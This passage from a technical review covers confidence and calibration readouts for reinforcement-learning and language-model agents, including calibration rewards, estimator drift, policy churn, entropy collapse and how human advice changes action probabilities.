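They first checked whether the model's own preference could serve instead. At 49% of the points where attempts had continued with different tools, the model's preferred tool had a lower success rate than an alternative. If there were two options each time, its preference was about as informative as a coin toss. Mistakes were also hard to repair. Of the failed attempts, 95% remained unrecoverable after going back one step, and 76% after going back four, so a warning is most useful before the agent makes the tool call.

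Their estimator reads the state and one candidate tool call and has two outputs, or heads, each between 0 and 1. The value head estimates V, and the confidence head estimates how reliable that value is. To train the confidence head, they gave it higher targets where the value head's error was lower. The agent proposes several tool calls and makes the one with the highest product of value and confidence. For example, it would choose a call with a value of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, which scores 0.45, over one with a value of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5, which scores 0.40.

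The main difficulty is the training data, because a log records only what happened after the call the agent made. Li and colleagues therefore train on pairs of alternative calls from three sources. Some pairs come from logged attempts that reached similar states and continued differently. Others come from a language model, which predicts how each alternative would continue and whether it would complete the task. The rest come from a simulator that gives each tool a random success probability and each transition between tools a random reliability, both loosely based on the logs, and multiplies these values along a path. For example, three tools at 0.9 with two transitions at 0.8 give a value of 0.9³ × 0.8² = 0.47, and five such tools with four transitions give 0.24. The simulated value therefore falls with every extra step, even when all the tools are equally likely to succeed.

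The estimator was least accurate on long tasks, where early mistakes can affect the most later steps. On held-out pairs, the correlation between the predicted and observed difference in value was 0.90 on TOUCAN, where a task takes about 3 tool calls, but only 0.31 on Toolathlon, where it takes about 13.

The evidence for the confidence head is indirect. Removing it lowered the average task completion rate from 49.7% to 45.7%, as judged by another language model. Removing the simulated pairs lowered the rate further, to 38.6%. The confidence score evidently helps the agent choose, but these results don't show whether values with high confidence scores have smaller errors, which a supervisor would also want to know.

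The agent in *MemRL* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) learns values that predict success well but are attached to memories rather than actions. It stores summaries of its past attempts and learns which ones are worth rereading, while the language model stays frozen. Each memory has a Q-value, which moves part of the way towards the reward each time the agent uses the memory in a task. This resembles the success table of Cruz and colleagues, except that it scores memories and takes no account of anything after the current task. The Q-values had a correlation of 0.861 with the success rate, which rose from 21.5% in the lowest group of Q-values to 88.1% in the highest. These are group averages, so the correlation for individual tasks would be lower. The agent also went through the same tasks up to ten times, which makes some agreement between Q-values and success likely. A memory that mostly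 comes up in easy tasks will get a high Q-value whether or not it helps. The figures concern success in the whole task, given a memory, so they don't show which command in the attempt was doubtful.

### Confidence stated in words

The easiest readout to obtain is a number the model writes itself, such as "confidence: 0.9" after an answer, because it needs no access to activations. But models tend to write high numbers whatever the question. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three open models on a large set of maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the numbers clustered at a few high values even for wrong answers.

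The studies of stated confidence discussed here score one complete answer to a question or one complete program. The model makes no tool calls, so its confidence in the step is the same as its confidence in the task. It is an open question whether the results carry over to an agent that states its confidence as a number before each of 13 tool calls.

### Overconfidence from rewards for correct answers

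Many language models now learn from a reward that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores (1 − 0.75)/0.43 = +0.58 and each wrong answer scores −1.73. GRPO then makes answers with positive scores more probable and answers with negative scores less probable.

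Ma and colleagues argue that this leads to overconfidence because the average reward is the total probability of all correct answers, so the model isn't rewarded for keeping its probability spread out when a question is hard. They claim to prove that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct answer, but a policy that divides its probability between two correct answers earns the same reward. Still, the reward doesn't penalize concentrating on one correct answer, and the updates encourage it by reinforcing whichever correct answers the model happened to sample. The model may then be just as concentrated on a wrong answer to a new question.

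The reward does not depend on the confidence number the model writes. Still, if high numbers accompany correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones, the updates will make high numbers more common in general.

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems. Its average confidence on a 2024 competition, apparently the product of its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The product probably covers only a short final answer, since 1,000 tokens at 99% each would give a confidence of 0.004%. The table shows averages over five sets of maths problems.

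| Readout | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The overconfidence error is meant to be the part of the calibration error that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it can't be larger than the calibration error. But the overconfidence error here is 0.362 and the calibration error is 0.248, so these figures must come from a different formula. The figures support the claim of growing overconfidence only for token probabilities. For stated confidence, both errors fell because the model gave more correct answers. AUROC fell for both readouts, and after training, stated confidence was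 barely better than chance at separating correct from wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues found less damage when they trained the same model with rewards for correct answers. The AUROC of its stated confidence hardly changed, from 0.719 to 0.732 on maths and from 0.657 to 0.642 on general questions outside the training subject. The calibration error fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on maths but rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on the general questions. Across the two studies, training on correctness alone did not eliminate overconfidence, and it sometimes made a readout worse.

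### Rewards for accurate confidence

A natural remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence c as well. Wang and colleagues give the reward used by one such method, known as RLCR:

reward = z − (c − z)².

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. A correct answer then earns 1 − (c − 1)² and a wrong one earns −c², so the average reward is

p [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

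The last form shows that the model's expected reward is highest when it states c = p, and that any deviation lowers the reward by the square of the deviation. At a 70% chance of success, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 0.7, 0.40 for stating 1.0 and 0.45 for stating 0.5, so overstating and understating confidence both lower it. Since the maximum is p², the model can also raise its expected reward by making its answers more likely to be correct.

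The z in front is necessary. With −(c − z)² alone, a model that accurately reports a 70% chance of success would average −0.21, and it could raise that to 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

In tests by Ma and colleagues, RLCR reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139, averaged over the same five sets of problems. However, accuracy on the 2024 competition fell from 40.0% with GRPO to 32.8% with RLCR. Ma and colleagues attribute this drop to a conflict between accuracy and calibration in an overconfident model. If the model's more confident answers are also more often correct, an update that raises accuracy tends to raise confidence too, while better calibration requires lower confidence. The conflict seems avoidable in practice, though, because Wang and colleagues found slightly higher average accuracy on maths with RLCR (65.3%)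 than with rewards for correctness alone (64.2%).

DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues, trains the answer and the confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence c. The reward for correctness changes only the probabilities of the tokens before the marker, and a second reward, −|c − target|, changes only those after it. The target is a weighted average of the success rate of the group of answers and the correctness of this one. With equal weights and six correct answers out of eight, the target is 0.875 for a correct answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

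With DCPO, the calibration error was 0.128, about a third of the error with GRPO, and average accuracy was 60.8%, as high as with GRPO. On a 2025 competition, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.951 with DCPO and 0.568 with GRPO. The gains were smaller on coding tasks. On one coding benchmark, AUROC rose from 0.693 to 0.796 and the calibration error fell from 0.393 to 0.223.

One weakness is that the absolute difference doesn't reward accuracy the way the squared difference does. Suppose 70% of a group's answers are correct, so the targets are 0.85 and 0.35, and the model can't tell which answers are correct. The average penalty is then 0.15 for stating 0.85 and 0.21 for stating 0.7, so the reward favours overconfidence. The optimality theorem of Ma and colleagues assumes a reward without this property, so it doesn't apply to the reward they use. The flaw may matter little on new problems.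 Using only the group's success rate as the target would remove the flaw, but in their tests that version had a higher calibration error, 0.209.

Calibration learned on one subject may carry over only partly to others. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with DCPO on maths, its calibration error was 0.122 on maths problems but 0.324 on general questions. The second figure is an improvement on the original model's 0.469, but it is still large for an agent that may face unfamiliar tasks.

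Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the numbers that a model tends to state before reinforcement learning begins, which they call its confidence prior. The model only learns from numbers that it actually writes. If it almost never writes 0.5, it rarely finds out that 0.5 would have earned more. For a model that chooses among fixed confidence values by a softmax, the push towards value i is

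πᵢ × (average reward for value i − average reward overall),

where πᵢ is the probability of writing that value. Take a question that the model answers correctly half the time, and score its confidence by −(c − z)². Stating 0.95 earns −0.45 on average and stating 0.5 earns −0.25. If the model writes 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.5 in the other 1%, the push towards 0.5 is 0.002. If it wrote each value half the time, the push would be 0.051, about 25 times as strong.

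Their measurements fit this account. After RLCR training, the model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also report that AUROC did not improve during RLCR training. That may overstate the problem, because the trained model had an AUROC of 0.824 in their final maths tests, compared with 0.719 for the original model.

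To widen the prior, they add a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (1 if correct, 0 if not). The training set contains equally many answers for each target value, so the model is also trained to state low and middling confidence. It learns to state the target confidence after every answer, but learns to reproduce the reasoning only from correct answers. With this added stage, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. All five methods they tried improved in both calibration and AUROC, without losing accuracy on average.

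### Estimators that stop working after further training

Probes and other fitted estimators have a different weakness, because the agent keeps changing after they are fitted. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by taking confidence estimators developed on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and applying them to a version of the model that had learned by reinforcement learning to search for information in several rounds before answering. The outcome was whether the final answer was correct, so the estimators measure confidence in the whole task. The table gives AUROC on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

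| Estimator | Main evidence | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE, logistic regression | How predictions change from layer to layer | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| MICE, random forest | The same | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| CCPS | Effect of small disturbances to the activations | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Statistics of the whole attempt | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| DACA | Agreement with the model before its later training | 0.659 | 0.656 |
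| P(Sufficient) | Whether the information gathered is enough to answer | 0.627 | 0.689 |

The estimators that were best on the original model declined the most, and CCPS ended up at chance. The Action Representation Probe wasn't among them, but it also depends on activations, so it might become less accurate with further training too. P(Sufficient) improved here, but its AUROC fell slightly on three of the four other sets of questions. Its probabilities were also badly calibrated throughout, with errors of 0.33 or more on those four sets.

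A supervisor might not notice such a failure, because the estimator still produces plausible probabilities. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the calibration error of CCPS rose from 0.022 to 0.405. CCPS did not collapse on the trained versions of two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, where its AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.71.

Ren and colleagues attribute much of the loss to changes in the text that the model writes before its answer. To test this, they gave both models the same search results and kept only the questions on which both gave the same answer. Some of the loss remained. Replacing the trained model's reasoning with the original model's recovered about half of this remaining loss for the two versions of MICE (44.5% and 51.9%) but only 11.1% for CCPS. The rest may come from the network itself, since the two models' activations for the same kind of task fall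 in visibly different regions.

Their repair uses the agreement between repeated answers, which remains informative after training. They keep the attempt fixed up to the point where the model gives its answer, have the model write five short answers from there, and measure how well these agree. If four say Paris and one says Lyon, and the original answer was Paris, the share that matches it is 0.8 and the gap between the shares of the two most common answers is 0.6. A third measure, based on entropy, is 0.69. They ignore capitals and punctuation when comparing answers, which deals with the problem of wording for short answers but wouldn't for long commands. The average of the three measures had an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 both before and after reinforcement learning. The five answers added only 0.8% to the number of tokens.

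The full method, StaR-TTA, first trains a scorer on labelled attempts by the original model, using that model's activations, statistics of the attempt and the three measures of agreement. It then adjusts the scores for the trained model with a small correction. It fits this correction by comparing pairs of new attempts and moving the one with more stable answers up the ranking, so nobody has to check whether the answers are correct. This step also uses how well the trained model's answers agree with the original model's.

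StaR-TTA reached an average AUROC of 0.721 on the trained model across four sets of questions. Most of that came from the scorer, which reached 0.704 without the correction. A logistic regression on the three agreement measures reached 0.680. The correction lowered the average AUROC when it had few new attempts to learn from, to 0.631 with two and 0.668 with four. With 64 attempts, the average was 0.716.

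Like the networks in an ensemble, the five answers can agree on a mistake. This could happen more often if training makes the model's answers more uniform, although agreement kept most of its value as a measure of confidence in these tests. Ren and colleagues compared only the original model with the trained one, so their results don't show how early in training an estimator starts to fail, or how often a supervisor would have to refit it.

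## Following confidence through training

To see when a readout changes during training, and whether learning caused the change, a supervisor has to measure it repeatedly under fixed conditions.

### Probe states and checkpoints

The easiest method is to average the readout over the states the agent visits as it trains, but this mixes changes in the agent's confidence with changes in which states it visits. Suppose the corridor robot spends half its time at junctions, where its top action probability is 90%, and half in open rooms, where it is 40%. The average is 65%. Later it spends 90% of its time at junctions, and its top probability has dropped to 80% there and 30% in the rooms. The average has risen to 75%, even though the robot is less confident in both kinds of place, because it now spends more time at junctions.

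The solution is to choose a fixed set of situations, called probe states, and measure every checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) on all of them. The procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the probe states before training starts and keep the set fixed.
2. Save checkpoints at regular intervals. At some of these points, also save a short burst of copies a few updates apart.
3. Load each checkpoint with learning switched off, and compute the readout for every action in every probe state. Use the same temperature throughout.
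4. Plot the results for each state and action before averaging anything.
5. Let each checkpoint play new episodes, and record how often it succeeds.
6. Repeat the whole training run several times from different random starting weights.

Choosing the probe states takes the most thought. States collected from a beginner agent leave out the later stages of a task, which it never reaches, and states collected from an expert leave out the situations that follow a mistake. It is safer to use a mixture of both and to include some states in which the supervisor knows the right action. For a language-model agent, a probe state is all the text before the next command.

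Repeating the training run matters because chance can determine which of two good options an agent comes to prefer, as it seems to have done with the two paths in the six-room building. Each run also needs its own curve. If five robots always turn left and five always turn right, their average is an even split, the same as for ten robots that each turn left half the time and right half the time.

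### Measuring how much a policy has changed

A confidence curve can stay nearly flat while the preferred action changes. At a temperature of 0.05, the corridor robot's entropy confidence rises only from 0.42 to 0.52 as its preferred corridor changes from B to A. It therefore helps to measure the change in the policy as well.

One measure is the total variation distance, which Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, use to compare two policies π and π′ in a state:

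W(π, π′|s) = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|, with the sum over all actions a.

The total variation distance between two policies is the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two policies have no action in common.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the entropy of the two policies' average, m, with the average of their entropies:

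JSD(π, π′) = H(m) − ½ H(π) − ½ H(π′).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also 0 for identical policies, and its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69. Compared with total variation, it gives little weight to small shifts between actions that are both fairly probable.

The third measure is the share of probe states in which the preferred action has changed. For a greedy policy, which puts all its probability on one action, this share equals the average total variation. For other policies the measures can differ, as in these three examples.

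| Change in one state | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Preferred action switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, from 50.1% and 49.9% to 49.9% and 50.1% | 0.002 | 0.000002 | Yes |
| Two actions, from 95% and 5% to 55% and 45% | 0.40 | 0.12 | No |
| Corridor robot, from half-trained to fully trained | 0.78 | 0.36 | Yes |

A count of switches includes the first change in full and leaves out the second, although the second matters far more to someone following the agent's confidence. But if the agent acts greedily, even the tiny shift in the first row changes its behavior. It is best to report both the number of switches and one of the distances.

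### RLInspect and the claim that confidence reaches 1

RLInspect, the tool by Kalra and colleagues, applies most of this procedure during training. After each update, it averages three quantities over a predefined set of states: the entropy confidence, the distance between the actions chosen before and after the update, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and new policies.

Kalra and colleagues demonstrated the tool on an agent learning CartPole. From about episode 650, confidence fell while both measures of change rose, which they attribute to large errors in the Q-value updates. The tool also showed that the gradients, which set the size and direction of each change to the network's weights, were close to zero in episodes 666 to 672. They connect this with the drop in performance, but the explanation doesn't fit well, because near-zero gradients should leave the policy almost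 unchanged and these appeared some 16 episodes after confidence began to fall. The rewards also became more variable between episodes 650 and 670, so a supervisor watching only the rewards would have noticed the trouble at about the same time. This single run shows that the readings can reveal a disturbance, but not that they can reveal it early or explain it.

Kalra and colleagues also claim to prove that the confidence of a well-behaved agent converges to 1. They argue that when rewards are positive, each update raises the Q-value of the best action, which raises its probability and lowers the entropy, so the entropy should fall to zero if training continues.

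A Q-value stops changing once it matches the reward that actually follows, and a softmax with a fixed temperature turns finite differences in Q-value into probabilities below 1. At RLInspect's temperature of 1, the fully trained corridor robot's entropy confidence stays at 0.002 with further training. Even if corridor A were worth 1 and the other two were worth 0, the largest difference that the dock's reward allows, the probability of A would be 58% and the entropy confidence 0.11. With only two actions, a probability of 99% at this temperature requires a difference of 4.6 in Q-value. Confidence converges to 1 if the temperature falls to zero and one action is strictly the best, but the last part of the rise then comes from the falling temperature.

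Confidence also need not rise steadily during training. As the half-trained robot learns that A is better than it thought, its estimate for A climbs from 0.675 to match B's 0.81, and then exceeds it. At a temperature of 0.05, entropy confidence falls from 0.42 to 0.15 when the two estimates are equal, then rises to 0.52 as A's estimate keeps climbing. Every update in this sequence is correct. A drop in confidence can therefore mean that the agent is giving up a wrong preference, and a supervisor who stopped training at the drop would stop it before the agent came to prefer A.

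### Policy churn

In practice, the policy often keeps changing as training converges, although Kalra and colleagues also expect it to stop. Schaul and colleagues studied two agents that learn Atari games from the screen, Double DQN and a version of R2D2, which is larger and has a memory. They took batches of states from each agent's stored experience and compared the network's greedy action in each state before and after a single learning update. On average over 15 games, the greedy action changed in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2. They call this rapid change policy churn.

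Double DQN makes about 10 million updates in a full training run, and its preferred action in an average state changes in roughly 10% of them, or about a million times. By comparison, a simple image classifier changed its label for the average handwritten digit about ten times during training. Exact planning methods on toy problems changed the policy about once per state.

Much of the churn is unrelated to improvement. Late in training, when scores no longer changed, the agent's preferred action still switched in about 5% of states at every update. This happened even in Pong, where the agent's play was arguably already perfect.

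In an informal survey, Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 people who work on deep reinforcement learning, including three of the inventors of the deep Q-network, how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10% of states. The answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, and the median was 1,000, while the measured number was about 1.

#### What causes it

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations. To check whether the agent was switching harmlessly between commands with the same effect, they gave R2D2 three copies of every action, but the switches were not mainly between copies. The churn continued when they trained on data from a frozen policy, so that the agent's own changes could no longer alter its experience. It also continued when they replaced the moving targets of Q-learning with the observed returns.

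It dropped sharply only when they froze every layer of the network except the last. They propose two causes and think both are necessary. In a deep network, an update based on a few experiences can alter the Q-values in every state, and the updates are noisy. Each update therefore shifts values slightly throughout the state space, in directions that have little to do with the states affected.

Such small shifts change the preferred action only where the action gap is small. When Schaul and colleagues used advantage learning, which widens the gaps, churn fell substantially. They also examined Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Well after the agent had learned to play perfectly, most of the remaining switches happened while the ball was still high up and the choice of move didn't matter. The critical moves near the end of the ball's fall changed less and less often.

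This makes churn less alarming than it seems from the million switches. Many different policies can earn the same reward, and an agent can drift among them without playing worse.

Low churn doesn't show that an agent is learning well, though. In the game Freeway, one of three training runs reached a high score, while the other two collapsed to zero and had much lower churn. In a preliminary test with an actor-critic agent, which learns its policy directly, churn was comparable to that of the other agents, then fell to zero by the end of training because the programmers had set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to shrink to zero. This schedule made the agent look more settled, as a falling temperature does.

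#### What a single checkpoint can show

The preferred action in a single checkpoint may be due to chance in the last few updates. If two actions are nearly tied, a checkpoint saved one update later might favour the other. Q-values and softmax probabilities are safer to report because they change less abruptly than the preferred action, but the same noise affects them too.

The bursts of copies in step 2 of the procedure address this. Suppose a supervisor saves ten copies, 20 updates apart. If action A ranks first in all ten, the preference is at least stable over that stretch. If A ranks first in only five, the agent has no settled preference between A and its rival, even if the latest copy gives A a clear lead. As with an ensemble, all the copies can still rank the wrong action first.

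The spacing between copies matters because changes in the preferred action don't simply add up. For R2D2, the share of states where the preferred action differed rose quickly with the number of updates between two copies, then levelled off, generally between 20% and 60%. Copies 100 updates apart differed little more than copies 20 updates apart. This fits the idea that churn mostly affects a subset of states, in which the preferred action switches back and forth.

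An agent's preferred action will differ in many states between two checkpoints from different stages of training, even if the agent has learned nothing in between. Suppose it differs in 35% of the probe states between checkpoints a day apart, and in 30% between checkpoints 20 updates apart. Then little of the day's difference is evidence of learning. Judging whether a person's advice had any effect requires the same comparison with checkpoints a few updates apart.

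### Reducing churn

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found churn in several other common methods, including soft actor-critic and PPO. PPO's limit on policy change doesn't prevent churn because it applies only to states in the current training batch. The same update can push action probabilities past the limit in any other state, including the probe states.

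They argue that churn feeds on itself. An update changes Q-values in states it wasn't meant to affect, which alters the preferred actions there, and the next update then learns from those altered values and actions. Their remedy, called CHAIN, draws a second batch of states at each step and penalises the network for changing its outputs on them. For Q-values, the penalty is the average of

[Q_now(s, a) − Q_previous(s, a)]²

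over the second batch, multiplied by a constant that sets its strength.

CHAIN reduced churn and usually improved learning, with especially large gains for big networks. On the simulated four-legged robot Ant, PPO with a network four times as wide as usual reached an average return of 3,014 after 10 million steps without CHAIN and 4,917 with it. On a simulated humanoid, the returns were 2,998 and 4,831. For soft actor-critic and a related method, steadying the policy often helped more than steadying the Q-values, which helped only slightly.

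Schaul and colleagues had found that churn also has a benefit. Because the greedy action keeps changing, the agent tries many different actions even without deliberate exploration. When they removed both the random actions and most of the churn from Double DQN's behavior, its performance collapsed in most games. But updating the network that chooses the actions only about once every 1,000 learning updates preserved most of the benefit, so an agent can churn much less without losing the exploration.

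An agent with less churn should give steadier confidence readings. It is not known whether they would also be more accurate, since Tang and Berseth measured returns and not calibration. A penalty on change might make a wrong preference slower to correct.

### Entropy collapse in language models

In language models, the usual concern is that the policy becomes too confident. During reinforcement learning, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities often falls close to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. The model then writes nearly the same response each time it gets a given prompt, so it has few alternatives to learn from.

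Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, tracked confidence using the average peak probability, which is the probability of the most likely next token, averaged over all positions in a training batch. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with PPO on three tasks. The first was competition maths, and the second was Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. In the third, a separate reward model scored answers for how much people would like them. The average peak probability quickly rose to about 0.99 on maths and Countdown, but only to about 0.88 on the third task. They attribute the difference to the rewards, which were all-or-nothing in the first two tasks and graded in the third.

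The average peak probability was 0.99 on both maths and Countdown, but the success rates were 57% and 64%, so this number is no guide to predicted success. It also exaggerates how fixed the model's answers are. If 980 of a solution's 1,000 tokens are certain and the other 20 are even choices between two options, the average peak probability is 0.99, but about a million different versions of the solution are possible.

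The measurement has the weakness described at the start of this section, because it averages over text that the model has just written. If training makes the model's writing more formulaic, the average peak probability will rise even if the model would be no more certain at any given point in an older text. Using a fixed set of half-written solutions as probe states would separate the two effects.

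#### Entropy and performance

An entropy bonus is the standard remedy, but it often does harm with language models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the vocabulary, about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which would make no sense at a given point. The bonus shifts some probability to these tokens. If they get 0.1% at each step, the chance of avoiding them all is 61% over 500 tokens and 0.03% over 8,000. This calculation assumes that one bad token ruins the answer, which is too pessimistic for a model that can correct itself. But the bonus did work less well with longer answers, as predicted. On Countdown, a mild bonus helped when answers were limited to 32 tokens but not when the limit was 512. At the longer limit, a strong bonus cut the success rate from 64% to practically zero.

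Their alternative rewards the model only for spreading probability among plausible tokens. One version, TRE-K, counts the two most likely tokens as plausible. The other, TRE-P, uses the smallest set of tokens that holds 99% of the probability. The table compares approximate peak probabilities late in training for both versions and plain PPO.

| Method | Maths: peak | Maths: solved | Countdown: peak | Countdown: solved | Preference task: peak | Preference task: reward |
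|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.99 | 57.0% | 0.99 | 64.1% | 0.88 | 3.24 |
| TRE-K | 0.96 | 58.3% | 0.67 in mid-training | 66.3% | 0.8 | 3.82 |
| TRE-P | 0.92 | 58.3% | 0.9 | 67.0% | 0.8 | 3.88 |

The less confident models did slightly better on every task. On maths the gain is only about one percentage point and might disappear if the training were repeated, but it shows that a lower peak probability didn't hurt. The drop to 0.67 with TRE-K on Countdown looked like a serious instability, but that model still finished ahead of plain PPO. These results and the failure of the strong entropy bonus mean that entropy has no fixed relation to performance. Performance depends on which tokens receive the probability, which a single average doesn't show.

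### Following individual actions

An average over all actions can hide the fact that an agent has mastered one and not another. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, follow each action separately. At each checkpoint they record what the agent does, and a program searches for short logical rules that reproduce its choices, such as "go faster if no other vehicle is crossing". The activation rate of an action is then

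(times the agent took the action and the rules prescribed it) / (times the agent took the action).

They suggest that this rate shows which actions an agent is more confident about. For a simulated car at an intersection, the rate was high for speeding up and slowing down, and lower for keeping the same speed. They attribute this to the car keeping its speed in many unrelated situations, which are hard to cover with a few rules. That explanation is about how regular the behavior is, and an agent could be fully confident in each of those situations. The rate also depends on the vocabulary the programmer provides for the rules.

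In a simulated warehouse where two robots fetch shelves, the overall share of the robots' actions that the rules accounted for rose from about 8% to almost 30% during training, and it levelled off before the reward did. The formula doesn't count the times when the rules prescribe an action that the agent doesn't take, so the rule "always go faster" would score 100% for that action. The search for rules makes such rules less likely, but a high share alone doesn't exclude them.

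Veronese and colleagues propose another measure, closer to the use of probe states. They apply the rules from two checkpoints to the same list of situations and compare the recommended actions. For each situation, they divide the number of actions that both sets of rules recommend by the number that at least one set recommends, then subtract the result from 1 to get the distance. If the early rules recommend only slowing down and the later ones allow either slowing down or keeping the same speed, the distance is 0.5. At the intersection, this distance to the final rules shrank more steadily than a distance based on the rules' wording. The program often produced differently worded rules for much the same behavior.

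Other signals come from the learning process itself. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) train agents to attack simulated computer networks and track changes in the Q-values, the update errors and the spread of the policy's raw scores. They argue that reward curves can hide serious problems in this setting. For example, an agent may repeat a low-value connection command that earns reward without advancing the attack. Its preference for that command would grow stronger with training, so a rising confidence curve would look like progress. They also report that replaying surprising experiences more often, a common way to speed up learning, can make learning worse in large networks without visibly affecting the overall reward.

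### Choosing which checkpoint to trust

An agent's performance can get worse during training as well as better, yet people often treat the last checkpoint as the finished agent and report its confidence. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a standard actor-critic method on simulated control tasks. They found that the policies people usually keep, either the final one or the best of those evaluated at intervals, can fall well short of the best policy the agent had during training.

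If the success rate falls while confidence stays level, the agent becomes overconfident. This can't be detected from the confidence curve alone, so every checkpoint plays new episodes in step 5 of the procedure.

Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend choosing the policy by separate validation runs, within a set limit on computation. However, taking the best of many noisy scores produces the same upward bias as taking the highest of many Q-values. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80%, and each plays 25 test episodes. The best of them will score about 93% on average. If the agent's stated confidence is also 93%, it will appear perfectly calibrated, although it is overconfident by 13 points. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes removes the bias.

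## Measuring the effect of new guidance

When a person approves an action and the agent's confidence in it then rises, the approval may not be the cause. The agent may have been learning to prefer that action anyway, or policy churn may have made it the top choice for a few updates. Even if the approval caused the rise, the agent may have learned nothing, because some methods add a person's advice directly to the action probabilities. To tell these cases apart, a supervisor first needs to know how the method applies the guidance.

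### Four routes, and a fifth for language models

The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) distinguishes four ways of building advice into a learning agent. Reward shaping adds a bonus or penalty to the reward. Value shaping changes the Q-values, and policy shaping changes the action probabilities. Decision biasing changes only the action the agent takes, for example by overriding its choice.

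These kinds of guidance have very different effects on a readout. At a temperature of 0.05, the fully trained corridor robot enters corridor A with probability 83.5%, B with 13.8% and the third corridor with 2.7%. Suppose someone wants it to use B, perhaps because people are working in A. They could give the robot a bonus reward of 0.2 for every trip down B, add 0.2 to B's stored Q-value once, approve B twice under the policy-shaping method explained below, or steer the robot into B by hand. With a step size of 0.5, the probability of B would change as follows.

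| Route | Right after the guidance | After one trip down B | After many trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus on every trip | 14% | 54% | 90% |
| One change to the Q-value | 90% | 54% | 14% |
| Two approvals, kept on file | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Steering by hand | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The bonus has no effect until the robot next goes down B, which takes an average of about seven visits to the junction. B's Q-value then climbs from 0.81 towards 1.01, which is more than the dock's reward, so it can no longer be used to predict success. The single change to the Q-value appears immediately, but each trip moves the estimate back towards what the reward supports. Steering has no effect here because the robot's estimate for B was already correct.

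Policy shaping also takes time if the person can only react to what the agent has done. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) points out that an agent is slow to learn a policy from feedback, and that feedback can't prevent a first mistake because it comes after the action. Advice given before the agent chooses can prevent the action.

A person can guide a language-model agent by adding an instruction to its context, the text that the model reads before it acts. This changes the agent's state but not its weights. Suppose an agent starts from the same saved context 100 times and deletes a folder in 20 of those attempts. After someone adds "do not delete anything" to the context, it deletes the folder in 1 of 100 attempts. The instruction takes full effect at the next command, and removing it returns the rate to 20%. The effect can outlast the instruction only if the agent keeps training while the instruction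 is in its context.

### The Advise algorithm

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced a method called Advise, which treats a person's "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. It has one setting, the teacher's reliability C, which is the probability that a label is correct. For each action in each state, the agent keeps Δ, the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals. If each action is judged by its own labels alone, the probability that it is right is

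C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.9 and two approvals, this is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988. An action without labels gets 0.5.

Several actions may be right in the same state under this formula. Griffith and colleagues go on to assume that the teacher has only one right action in mind, so an approval of one action also counts against the others. The probability of action a is then proportional to

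C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

Advise uses this second form. In both cases the agent multiplies the result by its own policy and rescales the products to add up to 1. For the corridor robot, two approvals of B have very different effects under the two assumptions.

| Corridor | Before | Each action judged separately | Only one action can be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.835 | 0.736 | 0.069 |
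| B | 0.138 | 0.240 | 0.928 |
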